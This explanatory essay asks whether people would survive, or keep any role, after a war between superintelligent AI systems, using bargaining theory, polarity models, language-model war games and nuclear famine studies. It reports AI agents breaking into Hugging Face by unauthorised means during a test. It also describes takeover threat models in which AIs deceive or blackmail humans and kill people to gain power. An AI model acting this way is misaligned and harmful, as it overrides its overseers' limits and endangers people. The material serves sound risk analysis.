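# Human Survival After a War Between Superintelligent AI Systems: What Role or Value People Would Keep

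## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

A war between superintelligent AI systems would be a conflict in which machines far more capable than any person use force or sabotage against each other, or seize each other's resources, either for themselves or for the states that run them. The question is whether anyone would survive such a war, whether the winners would have any use or regard for the survivors, and whether it would be acceptable for people to survive without power or to be replaced by the winners. No such war has happened, so the evidence is mostly argument, models, comparisons with history and a few experiments.

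Public debate about dangerous AI usually concerns the simpler case of a single system. In *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) explained the fear to American radio listeners with the old thought experiment of a system that is told to make paper clips and ends up getting rid of the people who try to switch it off. A second system of equal strength would change people's position, but it is not obvious whether they would be better or worse off. They might benefit from the rivalry, or they might be caught in the fighting.

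### How the question arose

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky avoids the question by assuming that people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would protect everyone. He answers that the balance does not help if the systems have goals different from people's and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on how the number and resources of all AIs compare with those of all humans.

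Much depends on that "if". One reader asked Karnofsky why systems with competing goals should cooperate at all, and added that a war between powerful AIs still looked like a bad outcome. Karnofsky replied that this was outside the essay's scope. He saw no clear answer, but thought it reasonably likely that systems developed in similar ways would share many goals, or at least find each other easier to work with than people.

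Connor Leahy described the opposite scenario in September 2026. He founded the AI safety company Conjecture and now directs the American arm of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. According to the newsletter Rainforth Report, he said on the news that there will eventually be billions of superintelligences, that they will fight each other for resources, and that people will be collateral damage. This is one viewer's recollection from the same week, so the wording may not be exact.

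The part of the claim about there being many superintelligences has firmer support. In *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an interview for the technology podcast Modern CTO, Leahy reasons that a superintelligence is software, that anyone can copy software, and that there would therefore be millions or billions of superintelligences. But he then describes a contest between these systems and people, whom they would outdo in business, weapons design and military campaigns. Large numbers alone do not establish that the systems would also fight each other, since the systems Karnofsky describes are just as numerous and they cooperate.

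Others had already connected superintelligent machines with war. Hugo de Garis wrote of an "artilect war", although its combatants were people who disagreed about whether to build the machines. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, has argued that conflict is one way an AI takeover could end in extinction.

### Superintelligence and the balance between systems

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and engineering. In the Modern CTO interview, Leahy similarly defines it as fully autonomous systems that are vastly more competent than humans at almost all relevant tasks, including politics, science, military affairs and persuasion. He concedes that nobody knows where the line is between present models and superintelligence. He prefers a blunter test for legislation, taken from a bill by the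 American senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which he paraphrases as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the United States government. This test has some merit for thinking about war, since a system could pass it while still being poor at many things people do well.

Large numbers of AI systems could partly make up for lower intelligence. Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay that AI systems with merely human abilities would be dangerous enough. If training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, then the computing power used for training could instead supply 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. The inputs are rough (he chose them to fit a scenario in which such AI arrives around 2036), but they suggest that a "side" in an AI war could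 be a population of copies as large as that of a big country, rather than a single mind.

Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence will come at all. The computer scientist Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the idea outright. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two forecasters who take it seriously but disagree about when it will come. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that a burst of progress before 2029 would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

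Three more terms describe how power might be divided among such systems. In a multipolar world, several systems hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. A singleton is a system or coalition that no rival can resist. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to defeat every rival at little risk, and whoever has one can turn a multipolar world into a singleton with little fighting. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants would probably give its owner such an advantage over every other actor in the world. If he is right, and one project builds a superintelligence well ahead of the others, there may never be a war between superintelligences, because two of them would never face each other.

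Some people want to build several superintelligences on purpose. Craig Kaplan, who has designed AI systems since the 1980s, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. He proposes to bring it below 0.01% by giving millions of people their own superintelligence and joining these into networks in which the AIs check each other's work. In their debate, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Shapira asked whether peaceful systems could survive next to a single "Caesar" trying to conquer everything. The two reached little agreement. Kaplan is in effect betting that a multipolar world would stay peaceful, but a Caesar would use that world as a path to a singleton.

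### Three kinds of war

In the most familiar kind of war, states fight each other and use AI systems as weapons and for planning and sabotage. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) summarises one such argument from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke its rivals to sabotage, going as far as attacks on data centres. People die in such a war much as they do in other wars, but the winner is a government, and at least its own citizens have some claim on it.

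AI systems might also fight for their own ends. Leahy has this kind of war in mind, and he doubts that a war led by states could stay under their control for long. According to Ashby's (2026) summary in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, he holds that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool" but an adversary that would destroy whichever nation built it. The victors would then include no government to represent people.

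"Their own ends" should not suggest anything grand. In the summer of 2026, Brumfiel recounts, more than a thousand OpenAI agents organised themselves in the middle of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They were pursuing a task that people had set them, by means that nobody had authorised, and in Bourgon's reading they understood this and did not care. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, compares the episode to a takeover attempt that lacked only the last escalations, namely treating humans as obstacles and wanting full control. A system at war "for itself" could be in the same position, with a goal that began as somebody's instruction. (The agents in this case worked together, which is a point for Karnofsky's assumption and against Leahy's, as far as one incident goes.)

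Mixed coalitions are harder to picture and perhaps more likely than either pure case. Karnofsky says AI systems without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail, or a sincere promise to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. They might also make a deal with a government to defend territory. He is writing about AIs united against humanity, but two AI factions at war with each other would have the same reason to recruit, because they would also need land, electricity and human labor. People would then be on both sides, and only the winner's allies would have a promise from the AIs in power.

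The kind of war can also change partway through. A state may start with AI systems it commands and later find that they no longer obey it, or that only the systems understand the plan.

### Four things that "role or value" can mean

A person can be alive, be useful to AI systems, hold power, and matter morally. She is useful if the systems get something from her that they would otherwise have to make themselves or do without. She has power if what happens depends partly on her choices, and she matters morally if her interests count for their own sake. These four things mostly go together in ordinary life, so the examples that separate them are slightly odd.

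A person can be alive without being useful, holding power or being given moral weight. A hermit might survive on an island that neither side in the war wants because the victors decide that removing him is not worth the trouble. He does nothing for them and decides nothing beyond his own beach, and they give his interests no weight. A dead novelist is useful to an AI system if her books help to train it, but she has no say in the matter. The founder of a trust can direct its money long after her death, because the trustees follow the deed whether or not they thought well of her. On most moral views, the interests of people who will be born in 2200 carry some weight today, though those people do not yet exist, do no work and cast no votes.

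On almost any ethical view, the hermit matters morally even though the victors do not care about him. So "do people matter?" can be a question about ethics or about a particular machine's motives, and answering one does not answer the other. The ethical question also applies to more than people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, lists digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the challenges that fast AI progress would bring. If some of the systems in a war were such beings, the war's victims would include machines.

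Writers on AI already separate some of these meanings without labelling them. Karnofsky describes humanity's defeat as a situation in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. People who were killed would lose everything on the list except, perhaps, their moral claims. Enslaved people would be alive and useful but have no power, and contained people may keep only their lives. A strategy paper for the United States from the policy institute RAND draws a similar distinction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, quotes its aim as including "humanity's survival with agency", and the words "with agency" rule out the hermit's island.

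### A scale of outcomes

Five outcomes cover most of what people have imagined for the aftermath. They run in order of how much people would control.

| Outcome | Who is left | Who decides how they live |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Nobody |
| Digital copies only | Recordings or running copies of some human minds | Whoever owns the hardware |
| A small kept population | A limited number of living people | Their keepers |
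| A self-governing group with a tiny share of resources | A community under its own rules | Its members, within limits they cannot move |
| People holding a large share | Much of humanity, or its descendants | People, alone or jointly with AI systems |

Digital copies rank above extinction because a victor could, in principle, restore or run them. Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy of a mind is the person or only a very good record of that person. Readers who think it is only a record will want to merge the top two rows.

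The kept population and the self-governing group differ in who has control, regardless of their size. Even eight billion people would be a kept population if they lived only as long as the victor allowed and it decided how many children they had. These two outcomes make up residual survival, in which some people, called the remnant, live on but hold little or no power over the future. Displacement is a broader term, meaning that AI systems have taken over the place people had in the economy, in politics and in the future, whether or not anyone died in the process.

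People could live well on a tiny share of the available resources. Earth receives roughly half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a community that kept all the sunlight falling on the planet would have a negligible part of the energy a spacefaring victor could collect. It would still have more energy than any civilisation so far, but it would have no way to defend its share.

The order ranks outcomes by how much power people have, which does not settle which outcomes are better. A kept population could live comfortably or be treated so badly that extinction seems preferable. Different groups could also end up in different rows. After a war between coalitions, the winner's human allies might hold considerable power while everyone else was dead.

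### What the published estimates measure

Most published estimates are about AI takeover in general, or extinction from AI by any cause. They are easy to misread as estimates about war between AI systems.

Several estimates concern the worst outcome, human extinction. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), says the median view among AI researchers in one survey was something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all" if people keep building it. In International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could...*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. In the same report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not give a figure because, he said, the outcome depends on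 choices still to come. The historian Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton chose 50% "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number".

Other figures are about control. Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and a takeover is compatible with every row of the table except the last. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's other much-quoted estimate, a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate covers the system's ability to overthrow the government, but not whether it would try.

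None of these can stand in for the chance that people die in an AI war, even as an upper limit. Two states could kill most of humanity with AI systems that obeyed orders to the end, which would be no takeover at all, and a united front of AIs could take over without any war among themselves. An estimate of the thing itself would have to multiply three quantities:

P(people die in an AI war) = P(several superintelligences of comparable power) × P(they fight, if so) × P(people die, if they fight)

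The published numbers do not separate these factors, and the last two in particular have to come from argument.

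## Whether superintelligent systems would fight each other

A war between superintelligences requires at least two that are running at the same time and can resist each other. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one such system or several would end up shaping the future. They call this the polarity problem, and in a draft paper of that name they try to reduce it to a comparison of times.

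### Whether there would be rivals at all

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume AI systems that plan, seek power and can improve themselves. The leader, meaning the earliest such system, has a motive to disable anyone who might later get in its way. A latecomer has a motive to put up a defence before that happens. In the simplest version of the model, a finished defence always holds and an attack on an undefended system always works. The outcome then depends only on how long an attack takes to prepare (AT), how long a defence takes (DT), and how far the latecomer lags behind the leader (LT). The leader ends up alone if

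AT < LT + DT

Suppose the latecomer is about 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader can strike on day 6, but the latecomer would be ready only on day 63, so a singleton is practically certain. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the latecomer is ready on day 18, and the chance of a singleton drops to about 0.3%. (It is not zero because the model lets each of these times vary by a few days.)

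Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacks to be quick and lags to be long. Research on computer security suggests that the attacker has the advantage when both sides invest little, because the attacker needs only one vulnerability and the defender will probably have found a different one. The defender may gain the advantage once it can find nearly all the vulnerabilities. A superintelligence would presumably search its own code very thoroughly, so evidence about small investments may not apply to it.

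Surprisingly, the speed at which systems become superintelligent makes no difference, since a slower transition delays both sides equally. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. In his example, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its progress accelerates, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, three months before its rival's progress accelerates in month 15. The disagreement comes from the assumption that a finished defence always holds. If a superintelligence can break defences designed by a much weaker system, the gap in ability matters and Bostrom is right.

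If Bostrom or Malo Bourgon is right about how large the leader's advantage would be, long fights over resources are unlikely. The war might be a single strike against a rival that was still weak. The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody speculates that people would see only the sudden, unexplained failure of some advanced AI systems.

Other assumptions make several survivors more likely. A system that does not know whether it is the leader has more reason to defend itself, because a faster rival may strike while it is still preparing its own attack. Each additional rival adds to the case for defense, since an attacker has to disable all of them to end up alone. Attacking is also much less attractive if the other systems would respond to a failed attack by retaliating or refusing to trade. If they would do nothing, even a small chance of success is worth taking. A singleton is therefore most likely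 when one project is months ahead and knows it, and a multipolar world is most likely when many projects arrive close together.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity's values, a single superintelligence has a 90% chance of going badly. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be aligned, and people might also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

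This argument holds only if the draws are independent. If the systems are all trained similarly and share many goals, as Karnofsky thinks reasonably likely, a flaw in the training method would affect all of them, and a thousand systems could amount to one draw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that lasting conflict between comparable superintelligences could make people its civilian casualties, and that a singleton may be the safer gamble if such conflict is likely enough.

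### Why a deal should beat a war

The timing model leaves out bargaining, which is a large omission because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war, since both sides know about it beforehand and could avoid it by agreeing on a division. Fearon was writing about states, but his reasoning requires only two parties that pursue their goals consistently, so it should apply to machines at least as well.

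Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share above p − a to a war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. So both sides do better than fighting whenever

p − a < A's share < p + b

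With p = 0.6 and losses of 0.1 each, A can expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two losses.

The costs of war include only losses that the systems care about. A war that killed every human but spared the data centres would leave the range at 0.5 to 0.7, unless one of the systems cared about people. If A minded the deaths as much as losing another 0.2 of the stakes, it would expect only 0.3 from war, and the range would then be 0.3 to 0.7. The wider range would make peace easier to reach, though B could use A's reluctance to fight to press for a better deal. A peace deal between the systems would not have to include people.

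Machines might also lose less in a war than states do. A system with backups in many places could treat the destruction of one site as a nuisance. If each side loses only 0.01 by fighting, the range of possible deals shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. The two sides can still reach a deal, but a small misjudgement of the odds is enough to make them miss it.

Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. That seems fair for most governments, but an AI system could like it. Suppose A values a share by its square, so that half the stakes is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. A war is still worth 0.5 to A, but A now needs a share of about 0.71 to match that, and B will not concede more than 0.7, so no deal is acceptable to both.

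In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls tastes of this kind conflict-prone preferences and describes how training could produce them. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system gains by giving up some of its own score to lower an opponent's. The result is something like spite, and to a spiteful system, its enemy's losses partly make up for its own. Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI system would lose nothing by going to war. The more realistic worry is that such preferences narrow the range of settlements both sides would prefer to war, which makes every other cause of war more dangerous.

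### What prevents the deal

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fight: private information and commitment problems. He finds a third, indivisible stakes, less convincing.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, B puts its own at 0.7, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, as before. A wants at least 0.5 and B wants at least 0.6, which add up to more than the 1 they have to divide. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating. Fearon writes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Japanese government knew much better than the Russians how good its reformed army was. Japan could not use this knowledge in the talks, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled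 the plan.

AI could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of them are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might also have crippled one side before the confrontation without its knowledge. Rendall and colleagues have rival states in mind, but two AI systems sizing each other up from outside would have the same difficulty. (Goldstein expects information failures in a war between AI and people too, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*)

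Unlike the Japanese general staff, two AI systems could show each other their true strength without revealing their weak points. Clifton suggests that they could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report back only the facts needed for a bargain.

A commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today and fighting would lose each side 0.1, so B can get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting now. Both know that A is about to open a huge data centre, which will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. A could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by force, so it would break any agreement that gave it less. The most it can credibly promise B is therefore 0.3. B attacks today because 0.4 is better than 0.3. As Fearon says of declining states, B is trying to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even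 if A would never attack.

Could A pay B in advance, by letting it have everything until the data centre opens? Fearon's full model allows for this. It treats the stakes as a stream of benefits over many periods, where each period counts for a fraction d of the one before. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, B attacks whenever

d × p₂ − p₁ > b(1 − d)²

With d = 0.9, the left side is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. If a war costs B a tenth of what the whole stream is worth, the right side is 0.01, so B attacks despite the advance payment. Systems that plan for a very long future would have a d close to 1, so a few months of generous payments would be worth almost nothing to them. This is perhaps the most worrying result for superintelligences, because rapid self-improvement would produce this kind of sudden shift in power. Fearon mentions one way to avoid war, in which the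 rising side hands over part of what makes it stronger. For example, A could give B half of the new data centre.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar difficulty. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the disputed stake by fighting. A then wants at least 0.65 of the stake to keep the peace, but B will let it have at most 0.55. No peaceful division satisfies both sides once the advantage of going first (here 0.3) exceeds their combined losses from fighting (0.2). Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim may not survive to the next round.

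Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has been enough to start wars on its own. Even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, they had already lived in peace with the same weapons. The cyberattacks in the polarity model are a more extreme case, because a successful one permanently removes the rival. The outlook may be better for wars that states fight with AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has since argued that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack.

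Sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. In a dispute between AI systems, data centres, chip factories and power stations would likewise be both what is at stake and a source of strength. But Fearon finds that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in the odds of winning. Computing power is easy to transfer in small amounts, each matched by a concession, so AI systems may have less trouble with this problem than Finland did.

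Some stakes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon argues that side payments or a lottery can nearly always create a compromise. Mafia bosses have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid fighting over them. In Clifton's example, two countries agree to draw lots for a holy site, but the loser has no reason to give up the site unless something binds it to the result. For this reason, Powell (2006) classes indivisible stakes as another form of commitment problem. Energy, matter and computing time are easy to divide. Two systems could not easily divide the position of a singleton, but they could in principle build one together.

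### Whether machines could keep their promises

Most of these routes to war involve a promise that nobody can enforce, but superintelligences might be much better than governments at making binding promises. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which two systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the data centre example, A and B could build a successor today that gives their goals equal weight and hand it all their hardware. The new data centre would then favour neither side when it opened, because there would be no separate A to exploit it. Both would need to check that the successor had the agreed goal and that the other had not hidden a copy of itself.

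A system could also change its own goals without merging with another. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might do this to cooperate, bargain and make promises more effectively. The change would persuade others only if they could at least partly observe the new goals. But the paper also lists threats and blackmail among the things such a system would get better at.

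*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) gives three reasons why these methods might fail. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a trustworthy successor or read another system's workings. Even a system that could do these things might not want to spend the time while a rival is catching up. And a very complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that an inspector could determine it only by running enormous simulations. The first two problems should fade if the systems survive the early period, but the third might never go away.

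Partial improvements in credibility could increase the harm from conflict, because a system that becomes somewhat better at making its threats believable may make more of them and then have to carry some out. Clifton is therefore unsure whether designing AI systems to be more credible would reduce the total harm.

Three years earlier, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a related danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that a system that chooses purely by expected consequences will bully others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a threat it believes. Whoever makes a binding commitment first therefore has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and one who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This advantage gives each system a reason to commit early, before it has thought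 very hard, but if both do so at once, they can end up like two drivers who crash because both threw out their steering wheels.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying. The same accident can be shown more simply with Fearon's numbers. With a bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7, A might commit to accepting no less than 0.65 and B to accepting no less than 0.4. Either demand alone would have allowed peace, but they add up to 1.05, which is more than the total of 1 available to divide.

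Kokotajlo argues that even if a superintelligence would be too smart to make such a commitment, an AI system might make one before becoming superintelligent, because the advantage goes to whoever commits earliest. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out ruinous threats by arguing that people cannot rewrite themselves, whereas an AI system may be able to bind itself permanently by editing its code. He thinks the problem might be serious but is not certain that it is.

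A 2025 post called *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a remedy, but within days its author announced a possibly fatal flaw in it. This left the more modest claim that the method could stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster. Clifton similarly suggests a way to limit the damage. Each system could add a clause to its commitments saying that if they clash with the other side's, the two will try another round of bargaining before anyone fights. This seems sensible and in both sides' interest, but they would have to think of it before locking themselves in, and a race to commit discourages that kind of thinking.

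Conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war, so war need not be the normal outcome. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals mostly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring one another, and it takes some of its examples from nature. The argument may not apply as well to superintelligent systems facing each other, because the essay is mainly about people and AI, and animals seldom have weapons that can eliminate every rival at once.

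The theory also does not provide a probability. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon from within political science, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but do not guarantee it, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is something like a coin toss. The reply is about states, but the same limit applies to machines. Fearon's model can show that war becomes more likely when a power shift is large or a first strike is valuable, but not how likely comparable superintelligences would be to fight.

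### Experiments with existing models

A few researchers have put present-day language models into simulated conflicts. In the most detailed of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios ranged from tests of an alliance to threats to a regime's survival.

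Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that player knew it was accidental.

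| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

In the last column, 7% is a single game and 14% is two, because each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

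The eight options at the bottom of the ladder were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to total surrender. A bargainer in a weak position would at least consider them, but no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

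In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. When a scenario had a fixed end, it used them in every game and won 75%. This resembles Fearon's declining state, which fights because waiting will make its position worse. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not vary them separately, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

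Another result gives some reason to doubt that credible promises will keep the peace. When both sides found each other highly credible, conflict sped up, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. This makes Clifton's worry about partial improvements in credibility seem somewhat better founded, although the models could not bind themselves to anything and could only build a reputation.

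Payne also describes two earlier experiments from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. However, in a 2025 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Payne ran with Alloui-Cros, covering nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when opponents exploited them.

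There is also evidence of cooperation outside such games. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents in a test had coordinated on a large scale. But agents on the same side have little to compete over, so their coordination is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

Payne's games are also a poor guide. The models played human leaders in roles loosely based on the Cold War, had nothing at stake, and could not inspect each other's code, build a joint successor or be destroyed. They were also far from superintelligent. A system that understood bargaining much better might make the concessions they refused, or see a safe first strike that they would have missed.

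The games are probably most informative, if at all, about the early period that worries Clifton, when AI systems can already do great damage but cannot yet prove their intentions to each other. Systems in that period may be close descendants of the models Payne tested.

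## How a war between AI systems would kill people

A war between AI systems could kill people through fighting, which destroys cities, power supplies and harvests. The build-up of each side's strength could also kill people, even without fighting, because mines, factories and power stations might spread until nobody could live on Earth. The evidence about fighting is better, because researchers have simulated nuclear war and its effects on food in some detail. Nobody has ever seen an industry that doubles every month, so writing about it relies mostly on estimates and arithmetic.

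### Deaths from the fighting

Two AI systems at war would presumably attack whatever keeps the other running, such as data centres, chip factories, power stations and cables. People depend on much of the same equipment. A grid that supplies a data centre also supplies hospitals, water pumps and cold stores for food and vaccines, so an attack on it would kill people even if neither side targeted them. Many deaths would come weeks later, as insulin ran out and tap water stopped being safe.

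Some systems might also kill people on purpose. Ryan Greenblatt considers this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which tries to estimate how many people would die if AI systems seized power. Mass killing could help a system seize power or keep it, and failed attempts could kill many people too. A weak system is more dangerous in this respect than a strong one, which can win without a massacre. Greenblatt also thinks mass death is more likely if there are many rogue systems, since only one of them has to benefit from, say, a pandemic. But a system that needs human allies for a while has a reason to keep people alive. In a war between coalitions of AI systems and people, those allies would be targets for the other side.

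Nuclear weapons are the best-studied way for a war to kill people far from the fighting. Peer-reviewed simulations of the climate, crops and fisheries suggest that most victims of a large nuclear war would starve. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. The effects would last for about a decade and be worst in the first few years. In the largest simulated war, the world's main crops produce around 90% fewer calories three to four years later.

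| War | Weapons used | Killed by the bombs | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| The United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the last row, famine threatens about fifteen times as many people as the bombs kill. The simulations use the 2010 population of the countries they cover, 6.7 billion, so roughly a billion people would still have food. Australia and New Zealand fare best, although they would probably receive many refugees.

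These totals depend on how people behave as well as on the climate. They assume that countries stop trading food with each other and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. In the largest India–Pakistan war, everyone would have enough food if people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared it equally around the world. Whether 2.5 billion people starve or almost nobody does therefore depends partly on shipping, payments and administration. A war between AI systems could disrupt all three, because they run on computers and both sides might attack those computers. The simulations also leave out wrecked infrastructure and radioactive contamination in the warring countries, so they probably understate the deaths there.

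AI systems fighting for themselves might not use nuclear weapons in this way. A system that ran on solar power would have a reason to avoid it, because the soot would block sunlight from its panels. The famine figures apply most directly to wars between states that use AI systems as weapons, since those states already have nuclear arsenals.

### What RAND concluded about extinction

The largest war in the table would kill most of humanity, but not everyone. In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI system could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not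 consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The RAND team examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team could not rule out extinction by pandemic, although isolated communities would be a serious obstacle to it. They found that heating the planet with very potent industrial gases was a real extinction threat in principle, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report leaves it unclear what AI would contribute to that.

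RAND also says an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

The first item on that list is reassuring for a war between AI systems. Two systems fighting over data centres have no reason to attack fishing villages in Greenland, and RAND concluded that none of its scenarios could end in extinction by accident. Until robots can run power stations, the need for human maintainers also restrains the systems, because a war that killed the engineers would soon leave both sides without power.

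But the RAND study covers only three threats. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to those three. The objection is fair but hard to test, because it concerns methods nobody has thought of. The study also leaves out a more concrete threat, the ordinary growth of an AI-run economy.

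### Why survivors are weak comfort

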